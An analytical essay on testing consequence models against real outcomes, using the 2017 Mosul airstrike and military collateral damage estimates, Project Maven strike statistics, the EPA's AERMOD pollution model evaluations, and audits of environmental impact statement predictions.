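At 8:24 a.m. on 17 March 2017, an aircraft of the US-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) dropped one guided bomb on a house in al-Jadidah, a district of west Mosul in Iraq. The target was two snipers on the second floor. The snipers died, but the house also collapsed on the families sheltering below them. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017), the official US account, reported that 101 civilians died in the house and four next door. Matthew Isler, the Air Force brigadier general who led the investigation, could not establish what had happened to another 36 people who, according to witnesses and journalists, had been at the building.

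A military file on the strike, archived by Airwars (2022), lists other death counts: 61 according to the Iraqi military, at least 137 bodies according to civil defence workers at the scene, and between 230 and 520 according to other reports. Anyone comparing a prediction with the outcome would first have to choose among these counts, the highest of which is more than eight times the lowest.

### What the planners believed about the house

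Iraqi counter-terrorism troops had held the same line for three days and kept the house in view. Neither they nor the coalition's aircraft saw civilians enter it. They had seen ISIS fighters driving families out of their homes, and intelligence analysts classed the district as ground that ISIS controlled and had prepared for battle. After the strike, Isler's team learned that a well-known neighbour had invited evicted families to take refuge in his house, the one the troops had been watching. The ISIS fighters knew the families were there. They had knocked holes in the walls between buildings to move around unseen, so watching the street revealed little about who was inside.

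The planners had worse information than three days of observation suggests. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days before the strike, according to documents that the military released and Defense Daily reviewed. Earlier reports to US Central Command also conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high.

John Richardson, the Army brigadier general who approved the strike, gave two reasons why nobody made even an informal estimate of collateral damage just beforehand. The snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building, and earlier observation of civilian movements had indicated a low probability that anyone was inside.

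His staff chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound-class guided bomb, with a delayed fuse, and expected its effects to stay on the second floor. They also considered a 285-pound bomb and versions of the GBU-38 that throw less debris and blast, but the strike director said they usually saved those versions for protected buildings such as schools, mosques and hospitals, a category that did not include ordinary houses.

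Isler concluded that if Richardson had known about the families, "he would not have approved the engagement", so the strike was a false permit by the commander's own standard. Isler also concluded that the strike was lawful. Both findings can be true because, as former practitioners explained for Just Security, the law judges proportionality by the harm that an attacker expects beforehand, not by the harm that follows. Testing a consequence model requires measuring how far the expected harm was from the actual harm, but a legal investigator can decide whether the expectation was reasonable without making that comparison.

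People disagree about whether the expectation was reasonable. Isler wrote that Richardson could not have predicted that there were civilians in the house. John Emery, who has written on collateral damage software and the ethics of targeting, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent because both its own earlier assessment and the logic of urban warfare pointed to a high probability of civilian casualties. The answer depends largely on how the military should have weighed the conflicting reports, and the released documents do not settle that. But Emery has a point about urban warfare, since the coalition had watched families lose their homes in the middle of a battle and did not know where they had gone.

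A low probability of harm in each strike can also add up over a day. The Mosul strike was the sixth of 81 weapon engagements the coalition carried out that day in support of Iraqi troops. If each had carried an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of hitting a hidden crowd, the chance of at least one such hit would have been 56%.

### Inputs, exclusions and a skipped step

The bomb contained 192 pounds (about 87 kilograms) of explosive. Engineers working for the investigation calculated that it should have damaged at most 16 to 20% of the house, at the front of the second floor. But the crater and the worst damage were at the back. Bomb disposal specialists also found residues of PETN and nitroglycerin, explosives that did not match the contents of a GBU-38. Isler concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that ISIS had planted at the back of the second floor, with more than four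 times the bomb's explosive weight (about 350 kilograms or more).

The coalition's findings concern its own bomb, so they deserve some caution, but the position of the crater is hard to explain without a second explosion. If the findings are right, the planners predicted the bomb's own effect fairly well but were wrong about who and what was in the house.

| What went wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|
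| Nobody on the coalition side knew that more than 100 people were in the house | Wrong input |
| Planners had no video for two days and had conflicting reports about the risk | Old and unresolved input |
| The bomb set off planted explosives | Exclusion, because the method leaves out secondary explosions |
| Nobody made an estimate just before the strike | Skipped step |

Neither the wrong input nor the exclusion alone would have led to so many deaths. Isler attributes the vast majority of the deaths to the second explosion, so the bomb would probably have killed far fewer of the families without the planted explosives. If the families had not been inside, the house would have collapsed on only the two snipers, even with the explosives. The exclusion in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method is therefore much more dangerous for a building that might be full of people than for an isolated bunker.

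If planners had made a hurried estimate instead of skipping the step, they might still have reached the same decision. They saw the house as a fighting position, and the method normally leaves the occupants of a military target out of the count. Suppose they had treated it as partly civilian. With invented figures of 4,000 square feet for the lower floors and 5 people per 1,000 square feet, they would have counted 20 people, a fifth of the real number. A density table for ordinary homes would not have accounted for a householder taking in people from the neighbourhood. Planners also did not expect the bomb to affect the lower floors, so they might not have counted anyone there. Still, an estimate of 20 might have made Richardson ask for a smaller weapon or another look at the house.

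### The dispute over calibration

One strike cannot establish how often the estimates are wrong. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit CNA who once led the Pentagon's efforts to prevent civilian casualties, has argued for years that the military should find out. In 2010 he and Sarah Sewall wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for the armed forces. The study is not public, but according to Defense Daily it called for using real-world data to validate CDE tools and processes. Lewis repeated the call in 2018 as co-author of *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, which stated that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data".

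The 2018 study proposed comparing past estimates with operational records to find the kinds of situation in which the method errs. Correcting any underestimates would prevent deaths, and commanders could also carry out strikes that they now rule out because the method overestimates casualties, if it does so in some situations. Lewis suspected that the errors involve strikes on buildings. He told Defense Daily that a "systematic problem" with these strikes caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving them.

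The military validates its tables of weapon effects, but Lewis wanted the final casualty estimate tested. In Mosul, more than 100 people died even though the prediction of the bomb's own effects seems to have been sound.

When Defense Daily asked how effective analysts' CDE software was, Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard replied that the department routinely updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. He added that it was "generally not practical" to produce statistics that isolate a particular tool's effect on civilian casualties, because so many other things affect them, including what the enemy does. Lewis strongly disagreed, calling such statistics both practical and necessary given the differences that he and others had observed between predicted and actual damage.

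They were partly answering different questions. To measure how many lives a tool saves, an analyst has to know how many people would have died without it, and Howard is right that this comparison is rarely available in war. Checking calibration requires only the estimate written down before each strike and a count of the people who died in it. The comparison of estimates with deaths should include the effects of the enemy's conduct, because planners need to know if the estimates are regularly wrong when the enemy hides explosives or civilians.

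Two people outside the government supported Lewis. Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting specialist, said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones. Chris Woods of Airwars also saw no sign that CDE was properly calibrated. Their support matters because Lewis wrote or co-wrote most of the official and semi-official studies that make this criticism, so those studies are not independent of one another. The Pentagon did not answer with a comparison of its own.

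Lewis told Defense Daily that the department had not acted because nobody there was responsible for this kind of work and the work had no dedicated resources.

### Counting the dead

A comparison also needs a reliable count of casualties, which is hard to get from the air. The interviewer in a PBS discussion with Lewis noted that the US had acknowledged 1,139 civilian deaths from 31,406 strikes in Iraq and Syria, or about one for every 28 strikes. She and Lewis had discussed why this was probably an undercount, and a main reason was that nobody can see inside a building after a strike.

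McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an assessment that Congress ordered from the research organisation RAND. Lewis was a co-author, and Isler reviewed the work before publication. The team wrote that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially in buildings. They reported that outside sources, such as journalists and aid groups, had alerted the military to 58% of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017. They also found that officials had dismissed some outside reports as not credible without asking the sources for more information.

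An undercount of deaths can hide an error in the model or, worse, lead an auditor to correct the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the model estimates a total of 300 deaths for a group of strikes that actually kill 450 people. The correct adjustment would raise the estimates by half. But if the auditor relies on the military's own reports, and these capture only 42% of the deaths, the share left after subtracting the outside reports, the auditor counts 189 deaths. The auditor then concludes that the estimates are too high and lowers them by more than a third.

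Strikes with low casualty estimates deserve the closest scrutiny. If planners expect no civilian casualties and nobody visits the site, the record will show an estimate of zero and an outcome of zero whether the house was empty or full. The record also omits strikes that commanders refused, a common problem when outcomes are known only for approved actions.

Militaries can count civilian casualties better, at least where there are troops on the ground. In Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Lewis wrote that reliable figures for Afghanistan existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, after commanders had set up reporting procedures and a staff to run them. Analysts could then use the figures to identify the causes of incidents and see which of the commanders' orders worked. Civilian casualties caused by the international force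 fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. By contrast, Lewis could find no Pentagon assessment of civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Garlasco told Defense Daily that the international force in Afghanistan had investigated strikes on the ground until 2015, and that the Pentagon no longer talked to victims and witnesses. He had investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the United Nations and saw no reason why the US military could not do the same. An air force with no troops nearby may find this harder than he suggests, but it could visit a sample of sites after the fighting has moved on, as Isler's team did in Mosul.

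### The 2022 plan and its collapse

In August 2022 the Pentagon published its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In the plan, the Pentagon acknowledged that targeting had largely focused on effects on the enemy, with fewer resources for understanding effects on civilians. To change this, it called for teams of intelligence analysts, engineers and urban planners at military commands, and for better data on where people live and how they move.

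Such data could have helped in Mosul. But none of the 14 actions for improving targeting includes comparing casualty estimates with outcomes. Of the two that come closest, one would use the findings of civilian harm assessments to inform targeting during operations. The other would make command systems store a digital record of each operation on a new data platform, to support later reviews. If that record had included the prior estimate, an analyst could have compared it with the later assessment.

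In September 2024 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a notice with interim guidance on combat assessment, the procedure for judging what a strike achieved. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) counted the notice as progress towards understanding civilians in targeting, but its evaluation of all 133 actions does not describe any comparison of estimates with outcomes.

The Inspector General found that the military had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already delayed the work when senior officials proposed in February 2025 to eliminate or sharply reduce parts of the programme. The secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, specialists had left or moved to other jobs, and the Army had stopped paying for the data platform. The platform might eventually have worked,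 but user testing had found it still unusable.

Even with a working platform, other gaps would have made a comparison harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had not set minimum standards, such as a common list of questions, for the teams that assess civilian harm. If one team records what planners expected and another does not, nobody can pool their cases. An earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, had recommended goals and measures for judging whether the plan worked, but the Pentagon rejected them.

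The Pentagon disputes parts of this account. The Joint Staff said the department already complied with federal law on civilian harm, and Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance. He expected a review of the policy to finish by the end of 2026. Critics thought the Inspector General was too gentle. The Pentagon's former head of harm assessments called the evaluation a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026), and Just Security noted concerns about the political independence of the Inspector General's office.

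The Intercept also reported that, in May 2026, the top US commander in the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. If he was right that the US could not corroborate such reports, the military could not check even a recorded estimate against the outcome of a case such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

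### Yemen without the estimates

The military does publish some outcomes. According to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243.

| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
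| 28 April | Saada | 68 | 47 |

The original table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the Saada strike, but the text below it reverses the two figures. The published totals add up only with the table's figures, so the text is probably wrong. A calibration study that used the text's figures would understate the deaths by almost a third.

The department does not publish how many civilian deaths planners expected before these strikes, and without that figure we can learn very little about the consequence model from the outcomes. If planners estimated that 75 civilians would die at Ras Isa and a commander accepted this because of the port's military value, the model was accurate and the dispute is about the commander's judgement. If they estimated two, the model or its inputs failed badly. If they misidentified the people at the site, or made no estimate, the fault lay in neither the model nor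 the commander's judgement. Any of these could have preceded the 80 deaths, and each would need a different remedy.

Publishing the estimates is less risky after a strike than before it, when they would warn the enemy. The department could release them a year after the strike, or publish only the total expected and observed deaths for a group of strikes. The totals would still reveal a large bias, provided the group included strikes with no reported harm. If it included only strikes known to have killed civilians, almost any model would appear to underestimate casualties.

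The Yemen figures may also change. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there in February 2026, and the unit involved had interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the three sites because the area was contested. Corrections can take years. The same annual report raised the military's acknowledged death toll for an April 2018 strike in Somalia from two to three, adding a teenage boy after civil society groups supplied new information. An analyst who had closed the case earlier would have used a figure one third too low.

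### AI-assisted targeting

Some of the information behind US strikes now comes from AI. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses computer vision to detect people and vehicles in images and video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation The Intercept published with Airwars, describes Maven's role in the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A third, a father of five named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

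If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the men in it as a threat. A detector with excellent recall can still contribute to a false permit if whoever receives the detection assumes too much about it. It can also put more people at risk than a weaker detector would, because it finds more vehicles to consider.

Airwars and The Intercept counted 64 US strikes in Somalia before Maven was introduced and 153 after. Civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, and the minimum number of deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about two thirds of the increase of 54 deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes and one third to the higher rate.

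The figures don't show that AI caused either part, because the rules on when commanders could strike also changed, and looser rules can increase both the number of strikes and the danger of each. Maven might have caused some of the extra deaths, or prevented others that the new rules would have caused. Investigators may also have become better at finding victims. The figures do count against a confident claim that Maven made strikes safer, and Shabibi uses them to argue that no evidence supports that claim. To isolate the effect of AI, an analyst would need to know which strikes relied on it and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules that did not.

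### What a number can and cannot decide

Some officers object to reducing the law's test of excessive harm to a number, with or without AI. Civilian deaths and military gains have no common unit. Gersten, the retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that casualty limits were an attempt by lawyers to quantify a moral judgement that belongs to the commander, and that they ignored the confusion and speed of war. By his account, the limit was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander, so somebody had judged the value of the target before setting the number.

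This is a good argument against basing the decision on a casualty estimate alone, but a weak one against testing the estimate. Whether 20 deaths would be excessive is a judgement that no measurement can settle, but a prediction that 20 people are likely to die can be right or wrong. That prediction is as necessary to Gersten's commander as it is to any formula. By Isler's account, Richardson's judgement in Mosul would have been completely different if he had known how many people were in the house.

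The strongest case for AI in targeting is that it could help find civilians before a strike. The 2022 plan asked for a report on how AI and augmented reality could help the military reduce civilian harm. Garlasco told Defense Daily about work with a US university on using aggregated mobile phone data to show when people are in an area. Such a tool addresses the failure in al-Jadidah, where planners didn't know civilians were in the house. But it could have missed them too if ISIS had taken their phones or the families had switched them off, and a planner who trusted it would then have been more confident that the house was empty.

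## The air dispersion model behind US pollution permits

US regulators compared AERMOD's predictions with measured air pollution before they adopted it as their main air dispersion model in 2005. A company that wants to build a large factory or power station uses AERMOD to predict how much the plant will raise pollution within about 50 kilometres, and officials rely on the prediction when they decide whether to grant a permit. The name stands for the American Meteorological Society/Environmental Protection Agency Regulatory Model, and the two organisations began work on it in 1991.

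### From the stack to the permit

The applicant enters how much of each pollutant the plant will emit, the height of the stack, the temperature and speed of the gas leaving it, and the size of nearby buildings. *Release of the regulatory AERMOD Modeling System* (Tillerson, 2026) describes the separate programs that prepare the other inputs. One program turns weather records into measures of turbulence, and another supplies the height of the ground. A third uses land-cover maps to estimate the ground's roughness, how much sunlight it reflects, and how much of its heat goes into evaporating water.

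AERMOD treats the weather as constant for an hour at a time. It calculates where the wind carries the plume and how far turbulence spreads it. In a simple textbook model of this type, the ground-level concentration C directly downwind of the stack is:

C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

Q is the emission rate, u is the wind speed and H is the height of the plume. σy and σz are the plume's sideways and vertical spread, which grow with distance from the source. The formula assumes that pollution thins out from the centre of the plume along a bell curve, both sideways and vertically.

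On sunny days, when warm air rises in some places and cooler air sinks in others, AERMOD keeps the bell curve for the plume's sideways spread but drops the one for its vertical spread. According to *AERMOD* (2003), an evaluation report from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the model then divides the plume into three parts. Sinking air carries one part straight to the ground. Rising air lifts another to the top of the mixed layer, the turbulent air near the ground, before it comes down. The rest breaks through into the calmer air above and spreads slowly. Near hills, when the air is stable and mixes little, the model also calculates how much air flows around a hill and how much flows over it.

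The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to specify which models applicants must use in Prevention of Significant Deterioration, a permit programme for large new pollution sources in areas that meet national air quality standards. The agency specifies them in a guideline, last revised in *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024). An applicant's plan must meet two limits. The national standard limits the total pollution in the air, so the applicant adds the model's prediction to the existing background level. The second limit, called the increment, caps how much pollution new sources may add. An applicant whose plan exceeds either limit can fit better filters or build a taller stack and run the model again.

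In 2024, the EPA lowered the annual standard for fine particles (PM2.5) from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre (Jones, 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). A federal appeals court rejected a challenge from states and industry groups in 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*). The lower limit leaves less room for error in the model's predictions. In an invented example, the background level is 8 and the model predicts that a plant will add 0.8, so the plant gets a permit with a total of 8.8. If the plant really adds 1.6, the true total is 9.6 and the permit should not have been granted. Both totals would have passed under the old limit of 12.

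### Seventeen sets of measurements

The developers of AERMOD tested it against 17 data sets, and Perry, Cimorelli and colleagues published the results in *AERMOD* in 2005. Ten of the data sets came from sites where buildings did not disturb the plume. In four of those ten, researchers released a tracer, a gas easily recognised downwind, and measured it with samplers set out in arcs. In the Prairie Grass experiment, researchers released sulphur dioxide half a metre above a flat Nebraska field for 44 ten-minute periods, with samplers 50 to 800 metres away. At the Kincaid power station in Illinois, researchers put sulphur hexafluoride into a 187-metre stack and placed about 200 samplers up to 50 kilometres away. The other two tracer studies were in Indianapolis and at the Tracy power station, in a mountain valley in Nevada.

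The remaining six studies used the sulphur dioxide that power stations and a paper mill were already emitting. Most ran for about a year, so they covered far more kinds of weather than a few weeks of tracer releases, but they had only 6 to 30 monitors each. A plume can easily pass between six monitors without any of them recording its peak.

None of these data sets has the gap that selective outcomes leave in the military's record, because the researchers chose when to release a tracer and no gate had removed the cases in which a model predicted high concentrations. They could measure concentrations during hours when pollution would be high without exposing anyone to a new factory's fumes.

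The developers used five of the ten data sets while building the model, mostly to find faults in it, and kept the other five for an independent test. In the EPA report, the ratio of predicted to measured peaks over periods of up to a day ranges from 0.77 to 1.11 for the first five and from 0.67 to 1.78 for the others. The model therefore did somewhat worse on the independent data, though it did not consistently predict too high or too low. The EPA has since tested later versions on many of the same data sets. As Oreskes and colleagues warned about groundwater models, data gradually stop being an independent test when modellers return to them after each change.

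### Comparing the highest values

The main test compares a statistic called the robust highest concentration (RHC), which Cox and Tikvart proposed in 1990. EPA's *AERMOD Model Evaluation* (2024) gives the formula:

RHC = X(N) + [M − X(N)] × ln((3N − 1) / 2)

X(N) is the Nth largest concentration, and M is the mean of the N − 1 values above it. N is usually 26. If, for example, the 26th largest value were 100 and the 25 values above it averaged 140, the difference would be 40. The natural logarithm of 77/2 is 3.65, so the RHC would be 100 + 40 × 3.65, or about 246.

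The formula assumes that concentrations become exponentially rarer as they increase, and it uses the top 26 values to estimate the highest. A single outlier therefore affects it less than it affects the raw maximum. If the largest value in the example were 100 units higher, the mean of the top 25 would rise by 4 and the RHC by about 15.

The choice of N can still matter. In *AERMOD v. 12345 Beta Options*, a presentation for the environmental group Sierra Club, Sears (2013) calculated the ratio of predicted to measured RHC for the Tracy data with two values of N. The ratio was 1.05, a slight overprediction, with N = 26 and 0.91, an underprediction, with N = 11.

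Testers calculate the RHC once from the model's predictions and once from the measurements, then divide the first by the second. A ratio below 1 means that the model underestimates the peaks, which leads to false permits, and a ratio above 1 leads to false blocks. The 2024 evaluation lists predicted and measured values for seven sites with long records, and they give these ratios:

| Site | 1 hour | 3 hours | 24 hours |
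|---|---|---|---|
| Kincaid (flat land) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Baldwin (flat land) | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| Clifty Creek (low hills) | 0.94 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Lovett (hills) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Martins Creek (hills) | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| Westvaco (hills) | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Bowline (large buildings) | 0.72 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Fifteen of the 21 ratios are within 20% of a perfect match, which is a good result for a model of the open air. Its predecessor, ISCST3, did much worse in hilly country, where it overpredicted peaks by a factor of 6.4 on average, according to the 2003 report. An error that large could have led regulators to deny a permit to a hillside plant whose real contribution was only a sixth of the limit.

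### What a matching peak leaves open

The test ignores when and where the peaks occur. Suppose the model predicts the highest concentration at a farm north of the plant on a January night, but the monitors record the highest one at a school to the south in July. If the two values are equal, the ratio is still 1. This suits permit decisions, because an official needs to know whether the plant will push pollution over the limit anywhere. But a ratio of 1 is little evidence that the model can predict the concentration at the farm on a given night.

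Perry and colleagues did not match predictions and measurements hour by hour because a small error in the recorded wind direction can make a sound model look bad. If the direction is off by a few degrees, a narrow plume misses the monitor that the model predicts it will hit. Such a mismatch matters little over a year in which the wind blows from every direction.

They also describe a study for the American Petroleum Institute that did compare predictions with measurements hour by hour, for sources near the ground. More than 70% of AERMOD's predictions were within a factor of two of the measurements. The scatter is about the same as in the earlier invented example of a noisy but unbiased model. AERMOD is therefore fairly noisy at predicting single hours, even though it predicts a year's peaks quite well.

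The model did worse on annual averages. Across the long-term sites without building effects, the average ratio of predicted to measured concentrations was 0.73, ranging from 0.30 to 1.64. Part of the error comes from the measurements. The monitors could not reliably detect sulphur dioxide below about 16 micrograms per cubic metre, and the record shows half that value for hours when the true figure may have been zero. Measured averages may therefore be too high, which would make the model's predictions look too low. The 9-microgram limit for fine particles is an annual average, so a decision based on it relies on the kind of prediction that these tests support least.

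The tests also used actual emissions and, at many sites, weather instruments on tall towers near the stack. An applicant has to forecast emissions and may have only weather records from an airport some distance away. The tests cannot reveal errors caused by the forecast or the distant weather records, although a post-audit of the finished plant could.

### Plumes behind buildings

Wind blowing over a building leaves a turbulent wake on the far side, which can drag a plume to the ground before it has spread out. The version of AERMOD that the EPA proposed in 2000 did not include the latest methods for this. After many commenters objected, the developers added an algorithm called PRIME, whose development the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, had sponsored. Inside the wake, the model uses PRIME's concentration. Farther away it blends the two calculations:

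total = γ × PRIME + (1 − γ) × AERMOD

The weight γ is 1 inside the wake and shrinks with distance from it.

Seven of the 17 data sets test this part of the model. One came from a wind tunnel in Australia, where researchers simulated stable air by hanging a miniature power station upside down from the ceiling. Perry and colleagues concluded that AERMOD generally predicted the peaks near buildings "within a factor of 2 or better", but 3 of the 11 short-term ratios in their table fall outside that range. The lowest, 0.25, came from a release 24 metres up at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, and the highest, 2.50, came from the wind tunnel.

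The EPA report summarises the building studies with an average ratio of 0.97, which hides these errors because overpredictions offset underpredictions. Overprediction at one building does not protect people downwind of another where the model predicts a quarter of the real peak. The Duane Arnold figure comes from only 16 hours of releases, so the true error could be considerably smaller or larger. The developers knew of the underprediction but did not tune the algorithm to remove it. That was probably wise, because the model overpredicted at a test reactor in Idaho with similar releases but more stable air, and a correction for one site would have made predictions at the other worse.

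In the EPA's 2024 evaluation the ratio for the same Duane Arnold release is 0.33, so the weakness remains.

### Low wind and the dispute over bias

Light winds are difficult for any plume model. The textbook formula divides by wind speed, so the predicted concentration grows without limit as wind speed approaches zero. Real plumes also wander in light wind instead of following a straight line. AERMOD allows for some of this wandering. The EPA later added an option that changes how the weather program calculates friction velocity, a measure of the turbulence wind creates as it drags over the ground. This option usually lowers the predicted peak concentrations.

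Sears objected to this option and two related ones while they were still experimental. She agreed that the original model predicted peaks closely, but pointed out that the EPA had developed the new options from experiments with releases near the ground, while large power stations use tall stacks. With the Tracy data, the friction option alone lowered the ratio of predicted to real peaks from 1.12 to 0.74, and adding another low-wind option lowered it to 0.53. At 0.53, a plant whose real peak was nearly twice the limit could pass.

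The EPA nevertheless made the friction option part of the regulatory model. The agency's later results are mixed. When testers left out the turbulence measurements, the option improved the hourly ratio at Tracy from 1.67 to 1.20 and at Lovett from 1.46 to 1.26, but worsened it at the Westvaco paper mill from 0.76 to 0.45. The EPA's Tracy result may differ from Sears's because the two used different inputs.

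The agency concluded that turbulence measurements matter more than the adjustment. Ordinary weather stations do not usually provide these measurements, and leaving them out can cause errors in either direction. At Kincaid, omitting them lowered the hourly ratio from 0.81 to 0.45 and raised the 24-hour ratio from 0.89 to 1.48.

Regulated firms see the opposite bias. Industry associations have asked the EPA to reduce the "conservatism inherent to air dispersion modeling", according to the consultancy ALL4. The field data give this complaint limited support if it is about AERMOD itself. The model clearly overpredicted at Baldwin and for some averaging times elsewhere, but its average ratio of predicted to observed short-term peaks is close to 1. The complaint is stronger if it is about the whole calculation. If an applicant has to assume that a plant runs at its maximum permitted emissions all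 year, the prediction will be too high for a plant that rarely does so, however accurate the model is. Tests based on real emissions cannot measure that margin.

### The 2024 revision and the 2026 version

In November 2024, the EPA revised its modelling guideline and released a new version of AERMOD. The agency's fact sheet, *Final Revisions to the Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2024), described the changes as improving accuracy, but most of them extended the model to other uses. Lakes Environmental's *U.S. EPA's Guideline on Air Quality Models Final Rule Revised* (2024) describes a method for road traffic and another for the conversion of nitrogen oxides into nitrogen dioxide. The EPA also added a way to process weather data over water.

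The EPA's evaluation found that the old and new versions gave identical peak values at every factory and power station in the old field studies. After running its own comparison, Iowa's environmental regulator told applicants to expect the same results unless they used one of the new options (Iowa DNR, 2024). These comparisons confirm that the revision didn't make the model worse, but they add no evidence about how well it matches the real atmosphere. The newest measurements in the EPA's evaluation date from May 1993.

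The rule was due to take effect on 28 January 2025, but the EPA postponed it that month. Permit authorities could still approve modelling plans based on the previous guideline until 29 November 2025, according to Lakes Environmental's *U.S. EPA's Guideline on Air Quality Models Published*.

The EPA released the next version in July 2026. EPA's *Model Change Bulletin (MCB) 19* (2026) lists 18 bug fixes and five enhancements. In runs covering several years, one bug had omitted the first hour of each year after the first from an output file. Another could produce negative concentrations of nitric oxide, which are physically impossible. These are failures of verification that had remained in a model with two decades of regulatory use. Most would rarely affect a permit. One missing hour in 8,760 matters only if it is among the worst of the year. But the effect depends on the options and data in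 each application, so Trinity Consultants' *EPA AERMOD Modeling System Update* recommends running a project through the new version instead of assuming that the result will stay the same.

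## Audits of environmental impact statements against what happened

An environmental impact statement forecasts what a proposed mine, motorway or other large project will do to its surroundings. Consultants or agency staff assemble it from many consequence models. An air dispersion model such as AERMOD may supply the pollution figures, while biologists may estimate bird deaths at a wind farm and economists the number of people the project will employ. The United States introduced these statements with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and governments around the world now have similar requirements.

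Officials may compare these forecasts with a fixed limit or weigh the predicted harm against the predicted benefits. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) covered US metal mines at a time when regulators generally could not approve a mine unless its statement predicted that the water would meet legal standards. Ministers in British Columbia weigh harm against benefits when a coal mine would damage caribou habitat but create jobs. In that case, predicting too many jobs can lead to a wrong permit just as easily as predicting too little harm.

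### Forecasts too vague to fail

In a 1987 post-audit, an American researcher compared 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 US environmental impact statements with what had happened. Few forecasts were plainly inaccurate, and unforeseen impacts were rarer still. But only 30% of the impacts were close to the forecast without qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. For example, a forecast that a road may disturb some wildlife is correct whether ten deer or a thousand leave the valley, and an official cannot compare it with a threshold.

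Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, counted the uncheckable forecasts separately. They used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions about 28 UK projects that had planning permission. They could audit 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the prediction was vague or ambiguous, or the result depended on timing. The accuracy rate changes a great deal with the treatment of those 377:

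| Treatment of the 377 unauditable predictions | Accurate or nearly accurate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 383 of 488 (78%) |
| Count only predictions shown to be accurate | 383 of 865 (44%) |
| Assume they were all accurate | 760 of 865 (88%) |

Of the predictions that could be checked, 78% came true. An official deciding how far to trust a whole new statement needs the rate for all predictions, which the audit can only place between 44% and 88%. This resembles the problem of selective outcomes, except that here outcomes are missing even though every project had permission. The missing outcomes may also differ from the rest. Consultants have little reason to be vague about a figure they are sure of, so vague predictions may be most common where they knew least.

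The 78% figure also does not measure how many of the permits were rightly granted, because it gives a prediction about a minor nuisance the same weight as one about a poisoned well.

Unforeseen harm seems to be uncommon. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across the 28 projects, although the missing data that prevented so many checks could also have hidden others. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise considers that statements rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate one. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a review of statements for large projects in India, found a strong effort to identify impacts, which is generally the easiest step, while estimating their size is harder.

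R. C. Buckley reported in 1991 that the predictions in an Australian audit of 181 statements were less than 50% accurate, according to *Who's assessing the assessments* in Canadian Consulting Engineer, which took the result from Joanne Treweek's work on ecological assessment. Comparing this figure with the British 78% doesn't show that Australian forecasters were worse, because "percent accurate" can mean either the share of predictions that came true or how close the predicted amounts were to the real ones. If a consultant predicts 50 tonnes of sediment and the river receives 100, an auditor could score the prediction as 50% accurate or simply as wrong.

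### Water pollution at 25 US mines

James Kuipers, a mining engineer, and Ann Maest, a geochemist, led a much more detailed comparison of one kind of prediction. They studied hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold, copper and zinc, often from rock that contains sulphide minerals. When miners break up this rock, the sulphides react with air and water to form acid, which dissolves toxic metals and can carry them into streams and groundwater. Some contaminants also leach out of rock without acid.

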